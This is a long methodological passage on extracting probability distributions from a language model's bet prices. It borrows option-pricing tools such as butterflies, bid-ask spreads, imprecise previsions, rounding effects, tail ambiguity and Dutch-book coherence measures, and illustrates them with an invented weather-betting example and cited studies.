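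A model that quotes both buying and selling prices allows a more cautious approach, which is to ask what range of distributions fits between them. Suppose that at strikes 0 to 3 the model buys at 0.05 below the bookmaker's price and sells at 0.05 above it, as in the invented results. By the same sums as for the bookmaker's smaller spread, a customer would then pay 1.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.60 for the butterfly at 2 and receive 1.05 + 0.05 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20 for selling it. The risk-neutral probability of exactly two wet days, which was 0.4 without frictions, could now be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. In general, a half-spread of s on each call (half the gap between its two prices) becomes 4s on the butterfly. The other outcomes widen by different amounts:

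| Wet days | Without a gap | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The probability of four wet days has the narrowest range because its butterfly is just the call at strike 3. The prices are consistent with one wet day being impossible or being the most likely outcome.

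Placing the strikes closer together makes the problem worse. With strikes h apart, the density is the butterfly's price divided by h², so it is uncertain by 4s/h² in either direction. For s = 0.05, this uncertainty is 0.2 when h is 1 and 20 when h is 0.1, which is far too wide to be useful. The limit in Breeden and Litzenberger's formula exists only if the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks to zero faster than h².

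Unlike a trader on an exchange, an experimenter can directly offer the model a ticket that pays 1 if it rains on exactly two days. With a half-spread of 0.05, this would give a range of 0.35 to 0.45, a quarter as wide as the range of 0.2 to 0.6 from the calls. The ticket is therefore better for estimating a single probability. The calls are still useful as a check, because if the ticket's range lay entirely outside the calls' range, the model's prices would be inconsistent.

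If the model's selling price is below its buying price, as Tak and colleagues found for mugs and notebooks, the lower end of the range is above the upper end. If the 0.35 and 0.45 were swapped, along with the buying and selling prices at the other strikes, a customer could buy the butterfly for 0.20 and sell it back for 0.60, so no probability distribution fits these prices.

### Lower and upper previsions

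The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around pairs of prices like these in a 1991 book. He called an agent's highest buying price for a claim its *lower prevision* and its lowest selling price the *upper prevision*. The two are equal in the special case of de Finetti's bookmaker, who must buy and sell on the same terms. When they differ, more than one distribution is usually consistent with them, as with Nau and McCardle's buying and selling prices. One can then calculate a new claim's average payoff under each of these distributions and take the smallest and largest values. Walley called this step *natural extension*. Applied to the model's call prices, it gives the figures of 0.2 and 0.6 for the butterfly at 2.

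In finance, the gap between buying and selling prices is a cost of trading, but for Walley it can be an honest part of someone's opinion. A person who has never heard of the town has little reason to prefer 0.40 to 0.35 as a price, and forcing them to name one number would give a false impression of precision. A language model's gap could have either explanation. Adding a detailed forecast to the prompt could help separate them, because it ought to narrow a gap that comes from ignorance. Another test would be to offer calls on the number of heads in four fair coin tosses. The model can work out those odds exactly, so any remaining gap must come from something other than ignorance.

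There is some evidence, though weak, that models treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Tak and colleagues offered a prize for drawing a red ball from either an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls or an urn with an unspecified mixture. Most of the models they tested nearly always chose the known urn. This looks like the behaviour of an agent with a wide gap between its buying and selling prices, but an indifferent model could also choose the known urn every time without giving anything up. A model might also have thought red unlikely in the other urn, and ruling that out would require offering the same prize for black. One version of Olmo 3 seemed to have no preference, but a closer look showed that it was mostly following the order of the options.

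### Habits that act like a spread

Some of the gap may come from risk aversion, whose effect nearly disappears when the stakes are small. Other causes remain at small stakes, and the simplest is a tendency to decline bets.

Suppose a model values the call at strike 2 at exactly 0.40. If it is offered the call at price c, its score for accepting minus its score for declining is k(0.40 − c) − d, where k measures how strongly it responds to price and d is a fixed reluctance to accept any offer. This difference is zero at 0.40 − d/k, which is therefore the buying price. When the model is asked to sell, the difference is k(c − 0.40) − d, so the selling price is 0.40 + d/k. At temperature 1, setting k = 1/0.03 and d = 5/3 reproduces the table of invented acceptances. Similar reluctance at the other strikes would produce the full range from 0.2 to 0.6, even though the model has a single exact value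 for every call.

Averaging the buying and selling prices cancels this reluctance if it is equally strong in both roles. It may not be, because the seller of this call can lose up to 2 units, while the buyer can lose only the price. Smaller stakes could make the problem worse, because if the model responds to the amount of money involved, halving the stake halves k and doubles the gap as a share of the face value.

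Models sometimes turn down offers for no good reason. Cedro and colleagues found that every model, in at least one scenario, tended to reject or undervalue money that came with no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, the models often called the offer suspicious. Some models also became less willing to accept at exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, and GPT-4o bought more Pampers at 35 and 40 cents than its purchases at nearby prices would suggest. A logistic curve cannot fit these local dips and spikes, so the experimenter should look at the raw acceptances and avoid round prices.

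If a model refuses every offer, there may be no threshold to find. Mixtral 8x22B turned down every payment up to €1,000 for a shock at half the user's pain tolerance. Partial refusal is harder to notice. If the model in the weather example refused to discuss gambling in a fifth of its replies, whatever the price, and the experimenter counted those replies as "no", the buying price would fall from 0.35 to about 0.335. If it refused half the time, the acceptance curve would never reach one half. Excluding the refusals solves this only if they are unrelated to the price. Replies can also fall outside the permitted answers for more ordinary reasons. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two labels it was supposed to choose between.

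Changes in wording can move a threshold further than any plausible change in belief. For the hour's wait, Cedro and colleagues got €5.32 from GPT-4o with their standard prompt and €2.49 when the user spoke in the first person. Mixtral's price fell from €7.95 to €0.55 when it had to give its reasoning first, and Llama's rose from €0.96 to over €1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers what models would pay from their choices between options, also reports values that vary widely across paraphrases. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the level of belief at which a model acts half the time also depends on wording, including whether the choice is presented as a bet. Repeating one prompt only makes the estimate for that prompt more precise, so a fairer estimate of the spread would use several paraphrases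 and include the differences between them.

The order of the options is easier to correct for. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios labelled A and B. When the two were identical, many models strongly favoured one label. To remove this bias, they presented every pair in both orders. If u is the model's real preference for one portfolio and t is the advantage of being listed as A, then A's score minus B's score is u + t when that portfolio is listed as A and −u + t when it is listed as B. Subtracting the second difference from the first and halving the result leaves u.

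An experimenter can correct for position bias by swapping the places of "accept" and "decline". The swap does not remove a reluctance to accept, because that reluctance follows the word "accept" to its new position. Buchanan and Foster consider position bias harmless in their setting because it determines the choice only when the options are equally good. But an acceptance threshold is the price at which accepting and declining are equally good, so with bets the bias affects choices at the very price the experimenter is trying to measure.

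### Bets with nothing at stake

Andersen and colleagues gave their subjects money to bet with, and the subjects knew that one of their nine bets would count. A language model normally has no money, and nothing happens to it when it wins or loses. A prompt can include an invented budget, such as the million coins Todasco gave each model, and should at least make clear whose money is at risk. Such details in the prompt can have large effects. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, giving a model a persona in one case made it choose the cheapest option every time.

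It is unclear whether a promised reward affects a model's behavior at all. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, saving different species or adopting different policies. Rankings fitted to each model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

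Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, summarize grant proposals, report on technical incidents and translate Chinese into English. The prompts presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Two prompts differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes offered.

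Across 8,400 pairs, the writing done for the preferred reward won 51.2% of the time, ignoring ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. When the prompt instead stressed the importance of the competition and told the model to do well, the model's writing won 76.8% of the time against writing done without that instruction, and the benefit was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations.

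Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations for why preferred rewards did not improve the models' essays. Larger differences in preference did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The models had room to improve, because their essays for preferred rewards were no better than those from the ordinary prompt, and telling them to try hard had produced better ones. They also took the rewards into account, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. The study did not include the most advanced models of the time, and rewards might matter in other settings.

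Despite these results, a model's accepted bets could be orderly enough to yield a probability distribution even if winning is worth nothing to the model, because accepting a bet is a choice and the rankings predicted choices well. But the results cast doubt on the usual reason for calling that distribution the model's beliefs. In the comparison with weighing iron, the ticket's payout was the standard kilogram, and a payout worth nothing to the model can't serve as a known weight.

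One reply is to tell the model in the prompt to finish with as many units as possible on average, since models respond to instructions even where they do not respond to rewards. Tak and colleagues gave such an instruction in some of their tests, but found that it was often unnecessary. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a gamble and a sure sum almost always by picking the one with the higher average payoff. For models without reasoning, the difference in average payoff often had little effect on the choice.

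If the model follows the instruction to maximise average winnings, a unit counts the same in wet weather and dry, so the pricing kernel is 1 in every state and q equals p. The experiment then measures the probabilities the model uses under that instruction, which may differ from those behind its behaviour in other tasks, such as ordering stock for the deckchair hire.

The instruction may also remove the reason for using bets. An obedient model could estimate the probability of each number of wet days, calculate the value of the call and compare it with the price. The bets it accepted would then follow from its stated probabilities by arithmetic. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about contracts roughly matched their stated chances of success, but they asked for both an estimate and a decision on every contract, so the models may have acted on the numbers they had just given.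 A better test would collect the bets and the stated probabilities in separate contexts.

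## Working from a few payoffs instead of a continuum

A few call prices determine the whole distribution of X, the number of wet days, only because X is a whole number. Most things people want to forecast, such as millimetres of rain or next month's inflation, can take any value, so an experimenter who asks about only some strikes has to fill in the rest of the distribution by assumption.

### Gaps between the strikes and beyond the last one

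Suppose the experimenter forgets to ask about strike 2 and has only the bookmaker's prices of 2.0, 1.1 and 0.1 for the calls at 0, 1 and 3. All three of these distributions give exactly those prices:

| Wet days | Bookmaker's own | Two humps | One spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The prices fix the total probability of one, two or three wet days at 0.8 and its average position at two days, but they don't determine how that 0.8 is spread around the average. When X can take any value, the same ambiguity arises around every strike, because a butterfly with strikes h apart gives only a weighted average of the density over an interval 2h wide.

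Hobson and Neuberger (2018), in *On the value of being American*, give a version of the butterfly formula that allows for uneven strikes. For neighbouring strikes x₁ < x₂ < x₃, the probability at x₂ is

[C(x₁) − C(x₂)] / (x₂ − x₁) − [C(x₂) − C(x₃)] / (x₃ − x₂)

Many distributions fit the same call prices, and the one the formula gives is unique only if all the probability sits exactly on the strikes. With strike 2 missing, the formula gives 0.9/1 − 1.0/2 = 0.4 for one wet day and 0.4 for three, which is the two-humped distribution. An observer who overlooked the assumption would report two humps when the bookmaker's distribution had a single peak.

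Beyond the last strike, a single price has to cover everything:

C(K) = Q(X > K) × (the average of X − K when X is above K)

If the quotes stop at strike 2, where the call costs 0.4, the chance of a wet holiday could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. It is 0.4 if there is no chance of four wet days, since 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and 0.2 if there is no chance of exactly three, since 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

The holiday can't have more than four wet days, but share prices have no upper limit, and a crash can be shallow or deep. Zhuang (2026), in *The Risk-Neutral Crash Frontier*, gives an example using a put, an option that pays max(K − X, 0) and so insures against a fall. A put worth 0.10% of the forward price fits a 2% chance of a crash that ends on average 5% below the threshold, and it fits equally well a 0.5% chance of one that ends on average 20% below.

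Measuring how much the missing tails matter requires knowing the true density, which cannot be observed in a real market. Shikhman, Dash and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated option markets in *Inverse Learning of Latent Risk-Neutral Densities from Irregular Option Quotes*, using three families of price movements, one with sudden jumps. Each simulated market had 2,048 combinations of strike and payment date, and the estimation methods were given noisy prices for 40 to 320 options.

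Shikhman and colleagues built two densities that differ only below the lowest quoted strike. About 3% of the probability is placed differently (the absolute differences add up to 0.061), yet the prices at every covered strike agree to the limit of the computer's precision. They also examined 126 independent ways of changing a density without altering its total or its mean. Of these, 95 moved the prices less than a hundred-trillionth as much as the change with the largest effect. The count depends on the grid and the range of strikes, and they claim only that the tail is unidentifiable, not the covered region.

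A good fit to the prices also did not reliably indicate an accurate density. A neural network called DeepONet and a smoothed histogram had similar average price errors (0.0087 and 0.0096), but their density errors were 0.16 and 0.28.

### Why more strikes can make things worse

The obvious cure for gaps is to ask about more strikes. This would work if the prices were exact, but a price taken from an acceptance curve is an estimate. Let each price have an independent error with standard deviation σ. The butterfly adds two of these errors and subtracts twice a third. Variances add with the weights squared, 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so the density estimate has

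standard deviation = √6 σ / h²

In the invented acceptance results, with 100 fresh contexts at each price, sampling alone would give a σ of about 0.004. Differences between paraphrases can be much larger, so this example uses σ = 0.05. With h = 1 the error is 0.12, which is large compared with the probabilities of one and two wet days, 0.2 and 0.4.

Suppose rain is now measured by the hour, so that X can be any number of days from 0 to 4, including fractions, and every value is equally likely. The true density is then 0.25 throughout that range. With strikes one day apart, the error in the estimated density is about 0.12, or half the true density. Halving the spacing quadruples the error to 0.49, and halving it again raises the error to 1.96, about eight times the true density.

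The butterfly's average differs from the density at K by roughly h²/12 times the density's second derivative, so halving the strike spacing h cuts this blur to a quarter. But it also quadruples the noise, and a flat density has no blur to remove.

Halving the spacing between strikes without adding noise would require cutting σ to a quarter of its value. That would take sixteen times as many independent paraphrases per strike and twice as many strikes, so the weather experiment would need about 180,000 queries instead of 5,600.

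Healy, Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Parametric Extraction of Implied Asset Price Distributions*, call this an ill-posed problem because small changes in the prices can cause large changes in the density. Errors that neighbouring strikes share are less harmful. If a particular wording raises three neighbouring prices by the same amount, the change cancels out in the butterfly. This is a good reason to use each paraphrase at every strike.

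### Round numbers

Repeating a question reduces random error, but it does nothing about a habit of rounding. Suppose a model states its call prices outright, agrees with the bookmaker about all of them, and rounds each to the nearest 0.5:

| Strike | Exact price | Rounded price | Butterfly from rounded prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.0 | 3 | |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
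| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single peak at two wet days has become two equal spikes at one and three. The prices are still coherent, since no butterfly is negative and the probabilities sum to one. Nobody could make a Dutch book against them, so a check for arbitrage would miss the error.

Rounding to the nearest r changes each price by up to r/2 and the value of a butterfly by up to 2r. Even rounding to the nearest 0.05 can therefore shift a probability by 0.1, as much as the entire probability of a completely dry holiday.

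Models round heavily, at least when they report confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Between 88.7% and 96.5% of the ratings were multiples of five. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three most common values accounted for at least 78% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right.

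Models favored multiples of five less strongly on unusual scales and under random sampling, but they still favored them. On a scale from 3 to 38, about a fifth of the values are multiples of five, yet those multiples made up 58% to 68% of the reports. At temperature 1, GPT-5.2 chose them 88.1% of the time on the ordinary scale. Confidence reports separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100, so the finer scale did not make the reports more informative.

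Prices probably cluster on round numbers too. In *LLM-SAA* (2026), the amounts that simulated customers would pay clustered at multiples of five, as real people's answers do. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that 89% to 100% of the percentages in models' investment advice were multiples of five. For the GPT-5.4 family, the share fell to between 63% and 69% when the models had to search the web.

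The habit depends on the task, however. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when they simply pick a number, and almost never choose a multiple of ten between 1 and 100. Accept-or-decline offers do not require the model to name a number, which is an argument for using them even though they are less efficient. Round numbers still affect the responses, however, as the dips in acceptance at round prices show.

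### Smoothing, fitting a family, or giving a range

Extra strikes become useful again if the experimenter draws a smooth curve through them instead of taking differences between neighbours. The curve pools nearby answers, which reduces noise but adds blur. However, Qin, Che and colleagues (2024) find in *Robust and Fast Bass Local Volatility* that the common method of smoothing the prices and then taking second differences is highly sensitive to the number of prices.

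Fitting a known family of distributions avoids the differences. The usual choice is a mixture of two lognormals, which Bahra prefers, but the evidence on it conflicts. Healy and colleagues cite work by Bliss and Panigirtzoglou in which the mixture often failed to converge and tended to produce spurious spikes, while smoothing implied volatilities gave more stable results. But in simulations by Shikhman and colleagues, the mixture had the lowest overall density error of any method.

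But the mixture can match two of the three simulated families. On the third, which has jumps, the best neural network's density error was 16.4% lower than the mixture's. Across all three, DeepONet's error was 39% lower than the mixture's for the 1% quantile, the level X has only a 1% chance of falling below. Assuming a family helps when it fits the distribution, and nobody knows which family fits a language model's. The mixture also has five parameters, too many for the weather experiment's four prices to determine.

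Whatever method a practitioner uses between the strikes, they still have to choose the tails. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitrage-Free Multi-Maturity Risk-Neutral Marginals*, match every quoted price exactly by assigning probability one interval at a time, then attach tails that follow a power law. A practitioner can swap in a different tail, because it only has to match the price and slope at the last strike. This is convenient, but it also means that a badly chosen tail can fit the quoted prices as well as a good one.

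Reporting quantities that don't depend on the tail is a sensible precaution. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) uses bets on temperature ranges, with an open range at each end. To calculate an average, it assumes that each further degree into the tail has 0.55 times the probability of the one before. It then repeats its main results with the median, which doesn't need that assumption.

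Another option is to pick the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most spread-out one that fits the prices. *Convex Optimization Over Risk-Neutral Probabilities* (2020) computes it for Bitcoin options. With strike 2 missing, this would divide the 0.8 equally, giving about 0.27 each to one, two and three wet days and flattening the bookmaker's peak.

The alternative is to give a range. With strike 2 missing, the probability of exactly two wet days can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and choosing a curve doesn't justify a narrower range. Zhuang uses linear programming to find such ranges for crashes. The method finds the highest and lowest values of a quantity among all the distributions whose prices fall between the quoted buying and selling prices.

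Working out the ranges together rules out combinations that separate ranges would allow. In the weather example, one wet day and three wet days can each have any probability from 0 to 0.4, but the two must be equal, so 0.4 for one and 0 for the other is impossible. In S&P 500 options from 2013 to 2023, considering crash probability and depth jointly ruled out a median of 36.6% of the area that separate ranges would have allowed. Using every available put, instead of the eight strikes nearest the crash threshold, shrank the remaining area by a median of only 5% to 18%, depending on the specification.

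For a language model, a range seems the better default, because smoothing and fitting both rely on some idea of what a reasonable distribution looks like. Finance has decades of experience to inform that idea, but nobody has comparable experience with a language model's prices.

### Tickets on "X exceeds K"

The experimenter can avoid much of the noise by changing the payoff. A ticket that pays 1 if X exceeds K, and nothing otherwise, has a price equal to the tail probability (ignoring interest). Calls reach that stage only after one round of differences. The average density between K and K + h is then the price of the ticket at K minus the price of the ticket at K + h, divided by h, with

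standard deviation = √2 σ / h

For σ = 0.05, the error is 0.07 at a spacing of one day, 0.14 at half a day and 0.28 at a quarter of a day, compared with 1.96 for calls at a quarter of a day. The error still grows as the strikes get closer, but far more slowly than with calls.

Ticket prices also reveal differences that barely affect call prices. Zhuang proves that moving a probability α from a distance ε below a threshold to a distance ε above it changes each call price by at most 4αε, but changes the probability of ending above the threshold by α. If α is 0.2 and ε is 0.01, call prices change by at most 0.008, while the ticket price changes by 0.2.

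Such tickets already trade on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Its contracts pay $1 if inflation, unemployment or the Federal Reserve's interest rate exceeds a given level, with a separate contract for each level. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) turn these prices into distributions by subtracting the prices of adjacent contracts. In July 2025, the contract on the rate being above 4% after the December meeting last traded at $0.40, and the one on its being above 4.25% at $0.22. The difference gives an 18% chance that the rate would be above 4% but no higher than 4.25%.

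The tail probabilities still need correcting because prices cannot go below $0.01 or above $0.99, and the outermost contracts trade so rarely that their last prices may be out of date. Diercks and colleagues start from the most likely outcome and work outwards, forcing the tail probabilities to stay in order, so that a stale price at the edge does not distort the middle.

The resulting distributions forecast well. Since 2022, the outcome with the highest probability on the day before each Federal Reserve meeting has always occurred. For headline inflation, the median was off by 0.063 percentage points on average, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. The distributions were also fairly well calibrated, although low inflation and low unemployment happened slightly more often than the prices implied.

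These markets are less noisy than the model in the example. According to *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026), the gap between buying and selling prices on Kalshi is about two cents for contracts near $0.50 and about five cents in the tails.

Tickets and calls can still imply different probabilities. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) compared tickets on Bitcoin passing a given price with the probabilities implied by Bitcoin options, and found an average gap of 0.063. The gap was widest for unlikely outcomes, where speculators may be overpaying for long shots. An experimenter who switches a model from calls to tickets should likewise expect some change in its answers beyond noise.

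### Asking about any strike

A model has one clear advantage over an exchange because the experimenter can ask it about any strike just by running more queries. If the first results leave a gap at strike 2, they can fill it. If the call at the last strike still costs 0.4, they can keep raising the strike until the price is close to zero.

It is worth including tickets that cover the tail. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions and on matching numerical forecasts about the same simulated worlds. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions but worse on the numerical forecasts at long horizons, because they made errors in the upper tail that a single threshold missed. A few tickets near the middle of the range could therefore make a model's distribution look much better than it is.

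The disadvantage is that a model may answer each question without regard to its other answers. On an exchange, traders keep neighbouring prices in line. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) looked at Polymarket, another betting exchange, where people can bet that an event will happen by any of several deadlines. A bet on a later deadline should never be cheaper than a bet on an earlier one, and it was cheaper by more than two cents on only 0.6% of days.

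Models' probabilities are less consistent. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, but every model's total was off on average, from 7.7 points too low to 16.6 points too high. When the question included the true rate, the models repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared. It arose only when a model had to come up with a probability itself, as it must at every strike of a call on the weather.

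If each price comes from a fresh estimate, the errors at neighbouring strikes may be close to independent, and the butterfly will not cancel them. Asking about all the strikes in one conversation might correlate the errors, but then the later prices would depend on the earlier ones.

Access to token probabilities avoids this problem for plain forecasts. When a model writes a number digit by digit, its digit probabilities define a single distribution over all the numbers it might write. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) shows how to use them to calculate the probability of exceeding any threshold, without sampling. For a two-digit rainfall forecast, the probability of more than 42 millimetres is P(first digit > 4) + P(first digit = 4) × P(second digit > 2 | first digit = 4). The probabilities for different thresholds can't contradict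 one another. However, they describe the number the model would write, including any bias towards multiples of five, and they don't come from bets it has accepted.

### Events with no numerical scale

Many questions have no numerical X to put in the formula. If the town has three hotels and the question is which will fill up first, "one hotel above the strike" means nothing. The experimenter could number the hotels and offer calls on the number, but this would only make a simple question confusing.

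Some outcomes, such as a storm being mild, moderate or severe, have an order but no defined distances between them. Tickets on "at least moderate" and "severe" still work, because subtracting one price from the other requires only an order. Butterflies can't be used here because their payoff depends on how far apart the outcomes are.

If the outcomes have no order, the only option left is a separate ticket for each one. Each ticket's price is then a state price, so there is no need to subtract one price from another, which would magnify the noise. The only check is whether the prices add up to one. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked a model called Jev separately whether each of three mutually exclusive labels applied to an item. The three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than one for 159 of the 160 items. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average total was 0.71. Dividing each probability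 by the total, as with the football bookmaker's odds, would correct either model's probabilities only if all three were wrong by the same proportion.

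## Prices that contradict each other

Contradictory call prices can be harder to spot than probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels that add up to 1.14, because each price can look reasonable. Suppose the bookmaker in the weather example raises the price at strike 2 from 0.4 to 0.7 and leaves the rest alone. The prices at strikes 0 to 4 are then 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, which still fall from each strike to the next. But the butterfly at 2 costs 1.1 − 2 × 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the implied probability of exactly two wet days is −0.2.

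A trader can collect that 0.2 by buying the calls at 1 and 3 for 1.2 in total and selling two calls at 2 for 1.4 in total. The position pays 1 if there are exactly two wet days and nothing otherwise, so the trader cannot lose money. The differences between neighbouring prices show the same mistake, because they imply that at least three wet days (a 0.6 chance) are more likely than at least two (a 0.4 chance).

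### The shape of a call curve

When bets settle at once, call prices have to meet four conditions. Each row of this table changes one of the bookmaker's original prices so as to break one of them:

| Condition | Prices that break it | What the trader does | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price is negative | −0.1 at strike 3 | Accepts the call and the 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The price never rises with the strike | 0.4 at strike 2, 0.5 at strike 3 | Buys the call at 2, sells the call at 3 | 0.1 |
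| The price never falls by more than 1 per unit of strike | 2.2 at strike 0, 1.1 at strike 1 | Sells the call at 0, buys the call at 1 | 0.1 |
| The curve is convex (no butterfly has a negative price) | 1.1, 0.7 and 0.1 at strikes 1, 2 and 3 | Buys the calls at 1 and 3, sells two at 2 | 0.2 |

The slope of the curve must stay between −1 and 0 because it is minus the probability that X ends above the strike. The curve must also be convex, so it never gets steeper as the strike rises, because X can't be more likely to end above a higher strike than a lower one. If the bets pay later, the steepest slope allowed is −e^(−rT).

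Prices that meet these conditions fit at least one probability distribution. In *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices*, Cohen, Reisinger and Wang (2020) give a version of this result that also covers options with different payment dates, and prove that comparing neighbouring strikes is enough. The weather example needs only five checks, one for each butterfly, because the curve starts with a slope of −1 and ends with a slope of 0, so if it is convex everywhere it also meets the other conditions.

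A gap between buying and selling prices can protect the bookmaker. With a half-spread of 0.05, as in the invented acceptance results, the trader would pay 1.15 and 0.15 for the outer calls and receive 0.65 for each of the two middle calls. Both sums are 1.30, so the trader no longer makes a sure profit but still gets the butterfly for free. Cohen and colleagues therefore distinguish between contradictions in the midpoint prices and *executable* arbitrage, which a trader could carry out at the quoted buying and selling prices.

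### What removes contradictions from a market

A trader who exploits a contradiction also helps to remove it. Buying the calls at 1 and 3 tends to push their prices up, and selling the call at 2 tends to push its price down, until no profit is left. Cohen and colleagues checked S&P 500 options minute by minute on the afternoon of 12 June 2020 and found very little executable arbitrage, except for about 15 minutes around the close of the stock market.

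Contradictory prices disappear even faster from basketball bets on Polymarket. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, took repeated snapshots of the orders in 3,042 markets over a month. They found only seven occasions during play when someone could buy both sides of a bet for less than the $1 that one side was certain to pay. The median one lasted 3.6 seconds, about the shortest time their snapshots could detect.

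Contradictions between separate markets were more common. A bet that a team will win by more than a given margin can't be worth more than a bet that it will win at all, but Polymarket runs separate markets for the two, and only the traders keep their prices consistent. Cheng and colleagues found 290 such contradictions, with a median duration of 16 seconds during play.

Traders also need a quick way to take their profit. In a Polymarket event with several possible winners, they can convert a bundle of "no" tickets into cash and "yes" tickets before the result is known. They can't convert in the other direction, so a trader who finds the "yes" tickets too cheap has to buy one of each and wait for the result. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) found in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* that contradictions were much rarer when traders could use the conversion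 to profit from them. They also estimate that traders made $1.086 million from arbitrage using the conversion and only $32,000 by waiting. This isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that prices stay consistent because traders can profit soon from correcting them. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) puts the total profit from arbitrage on Polymarket much higher, at about $40 million.

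When a language model answers each offer in a fresh context, nothing corrects prices that contradict each other. The context for strike 2 doesn't include the prices at strikes 1 and 3, so the model can't check its price against them. A trader who won 0.2 from the model could repeat the same trade again and again, because the next context wouldn't include the loss.

### Measuring the contradictions in a model's forecasts

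In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much a trader could win from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 100 stock-days, each being one company's shares on one date in the second half of 2025. The prompt gave the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The model had to give the probability that the next day's return, on the same scale, would fall in a certain range.

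The four basic ranges were below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. They combine into 14 events, such as "below −1 or at least 1", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session and treated the 14 answers as prices. The answers were stated probabilities, and no model accepted or refused a bet. Acceptance thresholds might be more or less consistent than these answers.

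Since de Finetti's theorem ties coherence to the absence of a Dutch book, Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the largest profit a trader could guarantee:

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The trader chooses stakes totaling at most 1 to maximize the profit in the worst outcome. This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

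Every linear program has a *dual*, a second problem with the same answer. Here the dual is

profit = min over π of [ max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ]

where π is a probability distribution over the outcomes and (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability it gives to event i. The guaranteed profit therefore equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest change that any one answer needs.

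In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A trader who stakes a third of a unit on each of the narrow ranges, and a third against the wide one, is sure to make about 0.011. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes the first two add up to the third.

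The same calculation works for the weather calls. The trader made 0.2 by trading four calls, or 0.05 per call, and the prices become coherent if each moves by 0.05, from 1.1, 0.7 and 0.1 to 1.15, 0.65 and 0.15. A half-spread of 0.05 was also just enough to remove the sure profit, so the measure can be read as the smallest half-spread that would have protected the model from a Dutch book.

### What Andrews and Sarkar found

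OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the most coherent forecasts, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. The profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding can't explain even these small amounts, because the answers had four decimal places and rounding could add at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the least coherent forecasts, with an average profit of 0.199. An event and its opposite could produce that much by themselves only if their probabilities added up to about 1.4 or 0.6.

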